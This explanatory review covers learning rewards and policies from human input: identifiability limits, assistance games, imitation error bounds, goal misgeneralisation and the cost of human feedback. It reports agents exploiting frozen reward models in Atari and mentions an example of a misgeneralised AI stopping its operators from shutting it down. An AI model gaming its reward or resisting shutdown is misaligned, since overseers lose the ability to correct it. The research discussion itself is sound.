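Nobody can write down a perfect demonstrator model, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that the model and the reward can't both be inferred from the same behaviour without further assumptions.

A person can be modeled as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. In the easiest case for the learner, it already knows what the person would do in every situation and only has to split this policy into a planner and a reward.

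For any policy and any reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward. So whatever the agent does, some reward compatible with the person's behaviour makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall. More observations don't help, because the theorem already assumes the learner knows the person's full policy.

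Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest theory. Armstrong and Mindermann tried this too, measuring the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Take a gardener who always goes round the flowers. The possible explanations include:

- The gardener dislikes crushing flowers and plans fairly well.
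- The gardener wants nothing at all and would take this route whatever the reward.
- The gardener's reward is 1 for doing exactly what they do in each situation and 0 for anything else, and they always take the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The gardener's reward is −1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and they always take the action with the lowest immediate reward.
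- The gardener loves crushing flowers and plans so perversely that they always avoid it.

Only the first is an explanation most people would accept. The argument that simplicity won't select it has three steps:

1. Running a pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, so a program for the pair becomes a program for the policy with one short addition. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
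2. A program for the policy needs only a few extra lines to produce any of the three degenerate pairs in the middle of the list. They are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Putting one minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner turns the first explanation into the last. The two signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the two explanations are about equally complex.

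The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such tricks by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as running a planner, picking the highest-scoring action and flipping two signs add at most a small amount, c, to a program's length. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, since picking the highest score takes only a short loop. But how small c must be is a matter of intuition, and which languages are reasonable is a long-standing open question.

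They conjecture, but have not proved, that the right explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give several arguments for this. An accurate planner would have to contain many facts about human biases. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, across cultures and within them, about what is rational, so choosing one account of a person's biases adds information that their behaviour doesn't contain. The conjecture seems likely, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the right explanation were among the simplest, its reverse would be just as simple and would have a robot crush every flower it could find.

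### Adding assumptions

Yet people regularly work out each other's goals, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that an IRL method needs some too.

One suggestion for inferring a person's goals is to look at how they reach a decision. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats anything Bob could hold except four tens, and Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win the money and have calculated that four tens are unlikely, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Her action fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites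 in this hand. Her reasoning would distinguish them, since she wants the money if she calculates the odds from the cards and wants Bob to win if she relies on his manner. But someone has to identify which process in Alice's brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner, and that requires further assumptions.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate a person's planning, to test how much a learner would have to assume. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. Because this does not rule out the reversed reward, they also assumed either that the learner knows the true reward for some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. They built in the assumption of near-optimality by training the network to imitate an optimal planner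 before it saw any demonstrations.

The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents moving around small grids, and all but one had biases, random noise or both. Shah and colleagues planned with each inferred reward and scored it by the percentage of the maximum true reward that the plan collected. Networks that assumed an optimal demonstrator averaged 67 percent, and those that assumed a Boltzmann-rational one averaged 80 percent. Networks that learned the demonstrator's planner averaged 90 percent when the learner was given some of the true rewards, and 86 percent when it instead assumed the demonstrator was near-optimal.

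Without either assumption, the score fell to about 3 percent, yet this version was the best at predicting what the demonstrators would do. On new grids, it predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves 72 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from near-optimality. This is the pattern to expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since a planner and a reward can together fit behaviour very well even when the reward is useless.

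A drawback of learning the planner is that a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm. For demonstrators with a bias but no random noise, an exact planner based on the false assumption that they were optimal scored between 88 and 99 percent, while the learned planners scored between 81 and 92 percent. With some noisy demonstrators, however, the exact planner scored only about 9 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that learners will need a middle ground between assuming particular biases and learning everything from data. They used no human demonstrators, and they made the strong assumption that planning stays the same across tasks, when people may well have different biases at work and at home.

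### Robots that stay uncertain

Another response is to change how the person and the machine act while the machine learns. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible rewards and updates them as it watches the human act. It does not adopt the human's desires as its own, so if it learns that its owner wants coffee, it should bring the owner coffee rather than want to drink coffee itself.

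Because both players benefit when the robot learns, the human has a reason to teach. Suppose a woman values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. She can make two items while the robot watches, and then the robot will make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If only her own items counted, her best choice would be two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that takes this as an expert's best performance will conclude that she prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and make 90 of them, worth 45.90. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.10 more than the 90 staples.

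An expert's best performance is not always the best demonstration, even for a robot programmed to assume that the expert is performing as well as possible. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot learned a more accurate reward and performed better when demonstrations were designed to teach than when they showed the expert's best performance.

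The game still relies on a demanding model of the demonstrator. It assumes that the human knows her own reward exactly, that both players start with the same probabilities and that they agree on how to interpret each other's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human to follow her half of the best strategy. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve these games that also let them stop requiring the human to be perfectly rational. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the original game takes place in a single environment, so different rewards can still fit the same behaviour.

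A robot can also ask for the information it lacks. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot requests extra demonstrations that focus on features the person paid too little attention to. In the new demonstrations, it treats the person as more reliable about those features and less reliable about the others. This assumes that the person's underlying reward stays the same throughout, and the researchers used simulated people to set both reliability levels.

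For years researchers could solve assistance games only when there were very few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a version of Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct change either of them makes to the blocks, and −1 for each incorrect change. The assistant uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, then searches for a good sequence of actions.

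With a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26 percent of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained by imitation, partly on records of an expert human helper, built about 3 percent and cut the actions only to 241. Sixteen real participants rated helpfulness out of 5, giving the AssistanceZero assistant an average of 3.1, the imitation-trained one 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. They were impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed other wrong ones by itself.

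The project also shows that the choice of demonstrator model matters. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two models that treated people as efficient builders, and both predicted real players badly. The models finished at least 99 percent of a house within ten minutes, while real players finished 80 percent. Assistants trained with these models did the worst. The final model combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people.

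AssistanceZero is good evidence that an assistant can work with a huge number of possible goals. However, all of these goals were houses, and the assistant had trained on many other houses, with rewards calculated from their blueprints. It had to infer which house a person wanted, but it was trained on the assumption that they wanted a house and that every correct block counted the same. A household robot would start with much less information, because its owner might care about the flowers, the time, the noise or something that no programmer had thought to include among the possible goals.

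## How learned objectives fail in unfamiliar situations

Even a learner with the right model of the demonstrator can fail out of distribution, meaning in situations unlike those in its training. A policy that copies an expert can drift into states the expert never visited. A learned reward can be inaccurate for the behaviour an agent finds by maximising it. An agent trained on a correct reward can learn to pursue something else that correlated with that reward in training.

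### How small mistakes build up

Behavioural cloning trains a policy on the states an expert reached, but when the policy acts, its own actions determine which states come next. Suppose a policy trained to copy a person's driving steers slightly too far left. The car is closer to the kerb than the person ever drove, so the policy has no examples of what to do there and is more likely to make another mistake.

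Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps and ε the policy's average chance of a wrong action in states the expert visits, and suppose each wrong action costs 1. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the policy somewhere unfamiliar, and it then gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 costs T, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. If the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, the expected cost is at most

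ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

The worst case puts all the risk on the first step. The chance of a mistake on that step is εT, and the expected cost is εT², which is Ross and Bagnell's bound.

With ε at 0.001 and the risk spread evenly, the cost is at most about 5 over 100 steps and about 20 over 200. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The best-known remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. It works as follows:

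1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the best of these policies has an expected extra cost of at most uTε, plus an amount that does not grow with T. ε is the lowest average error any one policy could achieve over the states visited during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with T².

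Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Extra laps of human driving did not help the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of training and never fell after 15.

Each round needed about 1,000 labelled images, or about 15,000 over 15 rounds. A person had to label each image with the correct joystick position for the situation the policy had reached. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., each round used 5,000 labels from a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the planner labelled those situations and later policies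 learned to get out of them.

### When the quadratic bound is too pessimistic or too optimistic

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that ordinary behavior cloning often avoids the quadratic penalty. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for assigning low probability to the expert's actions. Developers commonly train language models with the same loss.

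The main idea is to count whole demonstrations instead of single steps. Suppose a candidate policy departs from the expert at some point on one run in ten. The chance that it agrees with all of 50 demonstrations is about half of one percent, whether each run has ten steps or ten thousand. Training will therefore probably reject it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most

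8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 95 percent confidence, the shortfall is at most 14 percent of R. The length of the task does not appear in the formula. If the only reward is 1 for finishing, a longer task is no harder to copy. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length and not to its square.

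This guarantee requires that the expert always take the same action in the same state, that the candidate policies include the expert's own, and that the policy share parameters across steps, as neural networks usually do. If each step has separate parameters, the quadratic growth returns and DAgger can help. If the expert's choices are partly random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, even when the learner can query the expert.

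In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not increase the shortfall. They also proved that when their conditions hold, no method of questioning the expert can beat cloning on every problem. They allow that DAgger may still be useful, because real projects often break these conditions. For example, the kart's policy was a linear function of the pixels in a shrunken image, which probably could not represent a person's steering.

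The kart breaks another assumption behind this result. A policy can press the same button as the expert, but it will almost never choose exactly the same steering angle. It therefore departs slightly from the expert on every run, and these small differences matter if they grow.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitation policy's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. They constructed tasks in which the error when the policy runs is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the expert's data, up to a cap. This factor is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

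This is surprising because the systems Simchowitz and colleagues studied are stable, meaning that a disturbance dies away both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. But the learner does not know exactly how its actions affect the world. They consider two possible worlds, each with its own expert, and too few demonstrations to tell which world the learner is in. Each expert's policy keeps its own world stable but makes the other unstable. A learner that copies the demonstrations closely therefore risks being unstable in one of the two.

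The result covers any method that learns only from demonstrations, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice in the environment. But it is a worst-case result for policies that respond smoothly to the current state alone and are equally random in every state. Many robot builders already use other kinds of policies. Some use action chunking, where the policy chooses a short sequence of actions and doesn't observe the state again until it finishes them. Others use diffusion models, which can represent complicated distributions over actions.

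In a simulation of one of the hard systems, plain cloning did badly, a diffusion policy did better, and predicting actions in chunks of four or eight improved the diffusion policy further. In the long run, however, doing nothing beat every learned policy. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also limit the growth in error, even for plain cloning. But if the system itself is unstable and demonstrations are the only information, no choice of policy avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

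### A reward that is wrong where the agent goes

Practising in the environment lets an agent experience the consequences of its own mistakes, but this helps only if the reward scores those consequences correctly. A learned reward is fitted to a limited range of behaviour. The agent then searches for the behaviour that scores highest, and some of it may score highly only because the reward is wrong.

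A reward model with a low average error can still lead an agent to act badly. Suppose the model has data on 1,000 trips across a garden. On 999 of them the gardener takes the usual route, which has a true return of −6 and a predicted return of −6.01. The remaining trip cuts across a seedbed, with a true return of −25 and a predicted return of −5. The average absolute error is only about 0.03, but an agent that maximises the predicted return will cross the seedbed every time, for a true return 19 lower than that of the usual route.

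More generally, let ε be the average error over the training trips, and let p be the share of those trips that follow the rarest route. The agent chooses badly only if the model overrates the chosen route, underrates the best one, or both. These two errors can add up to at most ε/p, since otherwise the average would exceed ε. The agent's regret, which is how far its true return falls short of the best possible, is therefore at most ε/p. Here that limit is 30. If the rarest route made up one trip in a million, the same average error would allow a regret of 30,000, and if a route were missing from the data, there would be no limit. In most real tasks, the training data miss nearly all possible behaviours.

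Ibarz and colleagues saw this happen in their Atari experiments. In their normal method, the annotator kept comparing new clips as the agent improved, so the reward model kept learning about the agent's latest behaviour. To test the reward models separately, they took the one from the most successful run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

Although the frozen reward model had finished training before the new agent started, it did not do significantly better than the continually trained model in any of the nine games. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the new agents found behaviour that greatly increased the predicted reward while the true score fell sharply. These models had already helped to train a good player, so they were not simply bad models. They had learned from clips covering less than 1 percent of the first agent's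 play, and the new agent played in ways those clips did not cover.

Continued labelling fixed the loopholes, because the annotator could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common in the agent's play. Even with fresh labels, though, the true score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. Human annotators also introduced a different problem in Pong and Breakout. They favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. More labels of that kind would only have reinforced the error. When a language model supplies the rewards, developers must also choose whether to keep it fixed or update it.

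### Moving a wall and disabling two legs

A learned reward can also fail when the agent's surroundings or body change. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL partly to prevent this, and they tested it by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new agent in another.

In the maze used to test AIRL, the agent had to pass a wall on the left during training, but the only opening in the test version was on the right. A new agent using AIRL's learned reward reached the goal consistently, but only when the reward depended on the agent's location and not on its actions. Without that restriction, a reward can fit the demonstrations just by favouring the expert's usual move in each place. With the unrestricted reward, the agent kept taking the blocked path in the test maze.

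In a harder test, a four-legged simulated robot called the ant learned to run. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy copied with GAIL had run almost perfectly with four working legs, but it now scored −58.8 and did not move forward. An agent trained on AIRL's reward turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, scoring 130.3. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5.

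The inferred reward clearly carried over something that the copied policy did not, though the new agent scored well under half as much with it as with the true reward. The result may also be hard to reproduce, since *f-IRL* (2020) used Fu and colleagues' code for the two ants but could not match their AIRL score. Its own method also taught the disabled ant to crawl. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeated the maze and ant tests with a different reinforcement learning algorithm for each stage, added an ant with legs twice as long, and reported better transfer than behavioural cloning. All these tests kept the task the same, either reaching a marked goal or running forwards. They show that a reward can still work when the way to do the task changes, but not whether it would correctly score something that never came up in the demonstrations.

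### The agent that ran past the coin

Even if the reward is correct everywhere, the agent may not learn to pursue what is rewarded. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

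Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many different computer-generated game levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had produced the same rewards, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

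Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. To find out what the agent was pursuing, they made the wall at the end of the level permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. But the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin had usually been, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

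A success rate can suggest that an agent is pursuing a goal when it is not. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50 percent, since the coin is often on the way. The small difference could come from better dodging alone, and the trained agent kept moving right after missing the coin.

An agent can learn a substitute goal that only partly matches the reward in training. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

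The CoinRun reward was correct throughout, at 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. Getting the reward from another source would not have solved the problem, because a reward inferred perfectly from a human player, or measured by a sensor attached to the coin, would have been the same on the training levels. Intrinsic rewards have their own problems, such as distraction by noise, and an agent trained on one can also learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward.

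This is different from reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward for doing the wrong thing, as the boat in CoastRunners did. The CoinRun agent gets a low reward on the new levels because it is pursuing a different goal. Testing it only on the training levels would miss this failure. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal could be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its abilities to bring about a bad outcome.

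More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the agent looked for cheese in the top right corner, the researchers had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the corner.

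The experimenters knew which detail to vary because they had deliberately kept the coin on the right during training. They created the ambiguity themselves, so the experiment does not measure how common such failures are elsewhere. In a more complicated task, designers may not know that they have kept a similar detail constant.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Designers can prepare a robot for situations they didn't foresee by changing how it interprets its reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued that a robot should treat its reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and only for the settings the designer had in mind.

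In one example, a robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer writes a reward that favours short routes and penalises grass. The reward leaves out lava because the designer never imagined the robot would meet any. A robot that follows this reward literally may drive through lava.

Their method, inverse reward design, assumes that designers usually write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If w̃ is the list of weights the designer wrote and w* is the list that captures what they really want, then

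P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

Here φ̃ counts each feature, such as cells of dirt or grass, along the routes that the written reward produces in training. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to compute probabilities for the possible values of w*.

In training, the lava count in φ̃ is zero, so the lava weight has no effect. The written reward is therefore equally good evidence for a lava weight of 0, −100 or +100. The robot remains uncertain about the weight and can choose the route with the best worst case. Suppose one route has 5 cells of dirt and 1 of lava, another has 10 cells of dirt, and each dirt cell has a reward of −1. The total reward for the lava route could be anywhere from −105 to 95, while the dirt route always gets −10, so the robot takes the dirt route.

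Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in small grid worlds with no lava in training and 5 percent lava in the test. Robots using it entered lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector and saw only raw measurements of the terrain. It did less well when a classifier first sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target and the designer's reward used those labels. The labels are not a weighted sum of the raw measurements, which made it harder for the robot to infer both what the designer wanted and how unsure it should be.

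The robot is cautious about everything new, so it would avoid the unfamiliar cell even if it held a pot of gold. The experiments also used rewards that were weighted sums of features, and small worlds where the robot could plan exactly. If the true reward is not close to any of the possibilities the robot considers, there is no reason to expect the method to work well.

Inverse reward design also addresses a different problem from the one in CoinRun. It helps when the written reward is incomplete. Its robot makes a new plan in each environment, so it has no learned habit of running to the right. A neural network trained on the inferred reward could still learn a substitute goal.

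### Learning after deployment

A common reply to all these failures is that an agent can keep learning after release, so that new situations become part of its training. DAgger works this way, and so does the continued labelling that fixed the reward models in Atari. *CoinRun* reports an agent that kept learning in the test levels without any reward information and came to seek the coin. If the game had kept rewarding coins, an ordinary agent could also have learned that running to the end no longer earned a reward.

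This reply is strong when mistakes do little harm and someone or something identifies them. In DAgger and the Atari experiments, an expert or annotator had to keep supplying labels. Without a signal that distinguishes the coin from the end of the level, more practice would only make the agent better at running right.

Continual learning helps much less when mistakes are irreversible. When the kart fell off its track, the game put it back in the middle, and the next policy could learn from the fall. A robot that drives into lava is lost, although its records might help other robots. If thousands of robots run the same policy, many of them may make the mistake before anyone can update it. Some actions can also prevent people from correcting the system through further training. Langosco and colleagues give the example of an advanced AI system with the wrong goal that stops its operators from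 shutting it down.

An agent therefore needs to be especially cautious before irreversible actions, even if it can learn from ordinary mistakes. One way to be cautious is to always choose the action with the best worst-case outcome, but an agent that does this will miss every pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be better for the robot to ask its designer about cases that its reward does not settle. A robot that stops at the edge of the lava and asks can avoid the lava and still collect the gold, if it recognises the situation as new and somebody has time to answer.

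## What human input costs and whether it limits performance

Labeling data for DAgger, making new comparisons and answering a robot that stops to ask all take somebody's time, and how much time depends on the kind of input. An hour of work might produce 14 minutes of robot demonstrations, a third of an expert's written answer, or about 900 comparisons between short video clips.

### Steering robots by hand

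In teleoperation, a person uses controls to move a robot through a task while the robot records its camera images and movements. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that every recording needs a real robot and a person, who often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that apparently only a fraction of the data is useful. *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

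Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-DataFarm*, estimated with the help of an AI model that labour in North America costs about $290 per usable hour of recordings. The estimate assumes that an operator earns $40 an hour, although Compton (2026), in *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs*, reports a lower wage for simpler work. Zhang and colleagues' own operators needed 36 to 65 seconds for each recording of 11 to 28 seconds, partly because they had to put objects back between attempts. The estimate also assumes that a quarter of the recordings are unusable and that supervision and quality checks add 45 percent to the operator's cost. Other plausible assumptions give $190 to $520, excluding the cost of the robot. Zhang and colleagues were quoted about $117 an hour for the full service in China.

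Other projects report similar amounts of work. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation took two people and produced about 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour, while one person recording video of a human doing the tasks produced 45 minutes per person-hour. For *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two operators spent four eight-hour days on 600 demonstrations, or about six and a half minutes of operator time per demonstration.

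The total cost depends on what the robot has already learned. *PACT-VLA* (2026) used 675 demonstrations, lasting 9.2 hours, to teach a pretrained model to toast bread, load a dishwasher and pour coffee beans. At $290 an hour, that would cost about $2,700. Pretraining takes far more data. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives about 10,000 hours for the robot model π0 and 20,000 for LingBot-VLA, which would cost about $3 million and $6 million at the same rate.

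### Paying experts to write answers

For a language model, a demonstration is often an expert's finished answer. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimated that annotators needed about three hours to produce each model document for a test of web-browsing agents. At $15 an hour, that is $45 per document.

Specialists can cost much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for attorneys. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tally of advertised pay by the job board AITraining.jobs, shows that on 4 December 2026, work in law, medicine and finance paid $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another. An answer that takes three hours could therefore cost between $72 and $1,200.

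Experts may also write the criteria for marking other answers. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI, one worker joined a project where hundreds of people wrote ideal answers and then listed in detail what made them ideal. Each task took several hours. Adding the list takes more work than writing the answer alone, but a program can use it to mark any number of attempts at the same question.

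Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that annotated data probably costs more than computing. They cite a Bloomberg report that Scale AI, which sells such data, earned about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025.

### Why a comparison is cheap

Judging an agent's behavior can take little human time. In the classic example, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons of video clips and no demonstrations. The comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people in their experiments typically took three to five seconds to answer.

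*Preference Transformer* (2023) later produced double backflips from 300 comparisons. Its reward model could use the earlier part of the movement. A model that scored each moment separately failed because it could not count the rotations.

Recent prices for short judgements of text are also low. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), each label of a TikTok comment cost about 8 cents. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), each interpretation of the word "they" cost 41 cents, or 93 cents after the researchers discarded unreliable annotators' work. For *KoBLEX* (2025), legal experts revised or evaluated 80 questions and answers for about $75. None of these tasks involved comparing two answers, and comparing two long legal opinions could take much longer.

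A comparison also conveys little information. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a choice between two options carries at most 1 bit. The 900 backflip comparisons therefore conveyed at most 900 bits, about as much as 110 characters of plain text.

Mistakes reduce this further. Christiano and colleagues' model assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, so that 5 percent of answers are wrong even when one clip is obviously better. The most that such an answer can convey is

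1 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.71 bits

A comparison conveys even less information when neither option is clearly better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that this was a constant problem, even for trained annotators. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons yield only a few hundred bits per person-hour.

A demonstration contains much more information. In the *PACT-VLA* dishwasher task, the average demonstration lasted 112 seconds and recorded 14 action values 30 times a second, for a total of about 47,000 numbers. Most of these are easy to predict from the ones just before, so they contain much less useful information than the total suggests. But a demonstration still shows where the dishes go, how to hold them and what to do first. To learn this from comparisons, the robot would have to try different actions until it produced two clips worth comparing. The backflip needed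 so few bits because the comparisons only had to select among movements the agent was already making, and the agent learned the rest through reinforcement learning.

Comparisons are better than demonstrations for settling details, especially where people don't want the machine to act as they do. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. But people have to be able to answer the questions. If a car is unsure how fast to merge, between 20 and 30 miles per hour, asking someone to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 would in theory halve the range, but nobody could feel the difference. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the most efficient order is to collect demonstrations first and then ask for comparisons. In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, adding demonstrations to comparisons typically halved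 the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

### Programs that learned without human examples

A policy that copies an expert perfectly will perform only as well as the expert. Silver and Sutton argue more broadly that imitating people is unlikely to produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields. They also argue that the best human data is running out and that human judges cannot reward strategies whose value they don't recognize.

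The board game Go provides the best-known evidence. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), started with random moves and used no human games. After three days of playing itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

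That match does not isolate the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better neural network and search method. Two other tests come closer to isolating it. In the first, the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate human games. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. In the second, a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used the same kind of network and learning algorithm, but it had started from human games and kept some hand-designed features.

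The results in Go therefore show that copying people can limit performance and that human examples can be unnecessary, but not that starting from human examples limits how strong a program can become. AlphaGo Master started from them and won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for writing formal mathematical proofs, also started from human work. According to Silver and Sutton, it was trained on about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Like a human comparison, the checker's verdict on a proof provides at most 1 bit of information, but no person has to supply it. At four seconds each, 100 million human judgements would take one person about 55 years of full-time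 work, and checking a difficult formal proof would take a person longer than four seconds.

These verdicts take little human time but a lot of computing. A language model may generate thousands of words before it receives a verdict on its answer. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on the longest chains of reasoning yields less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens.

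The Chinese company DeepSeek applied the same idea to a general language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It trained a pretrained model on problems whose answers a program could check, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. In DeepSeek's original report, from January 2025, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of example solutions, partly to make the reasoning readable.

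### Learning to beat the demonstrator

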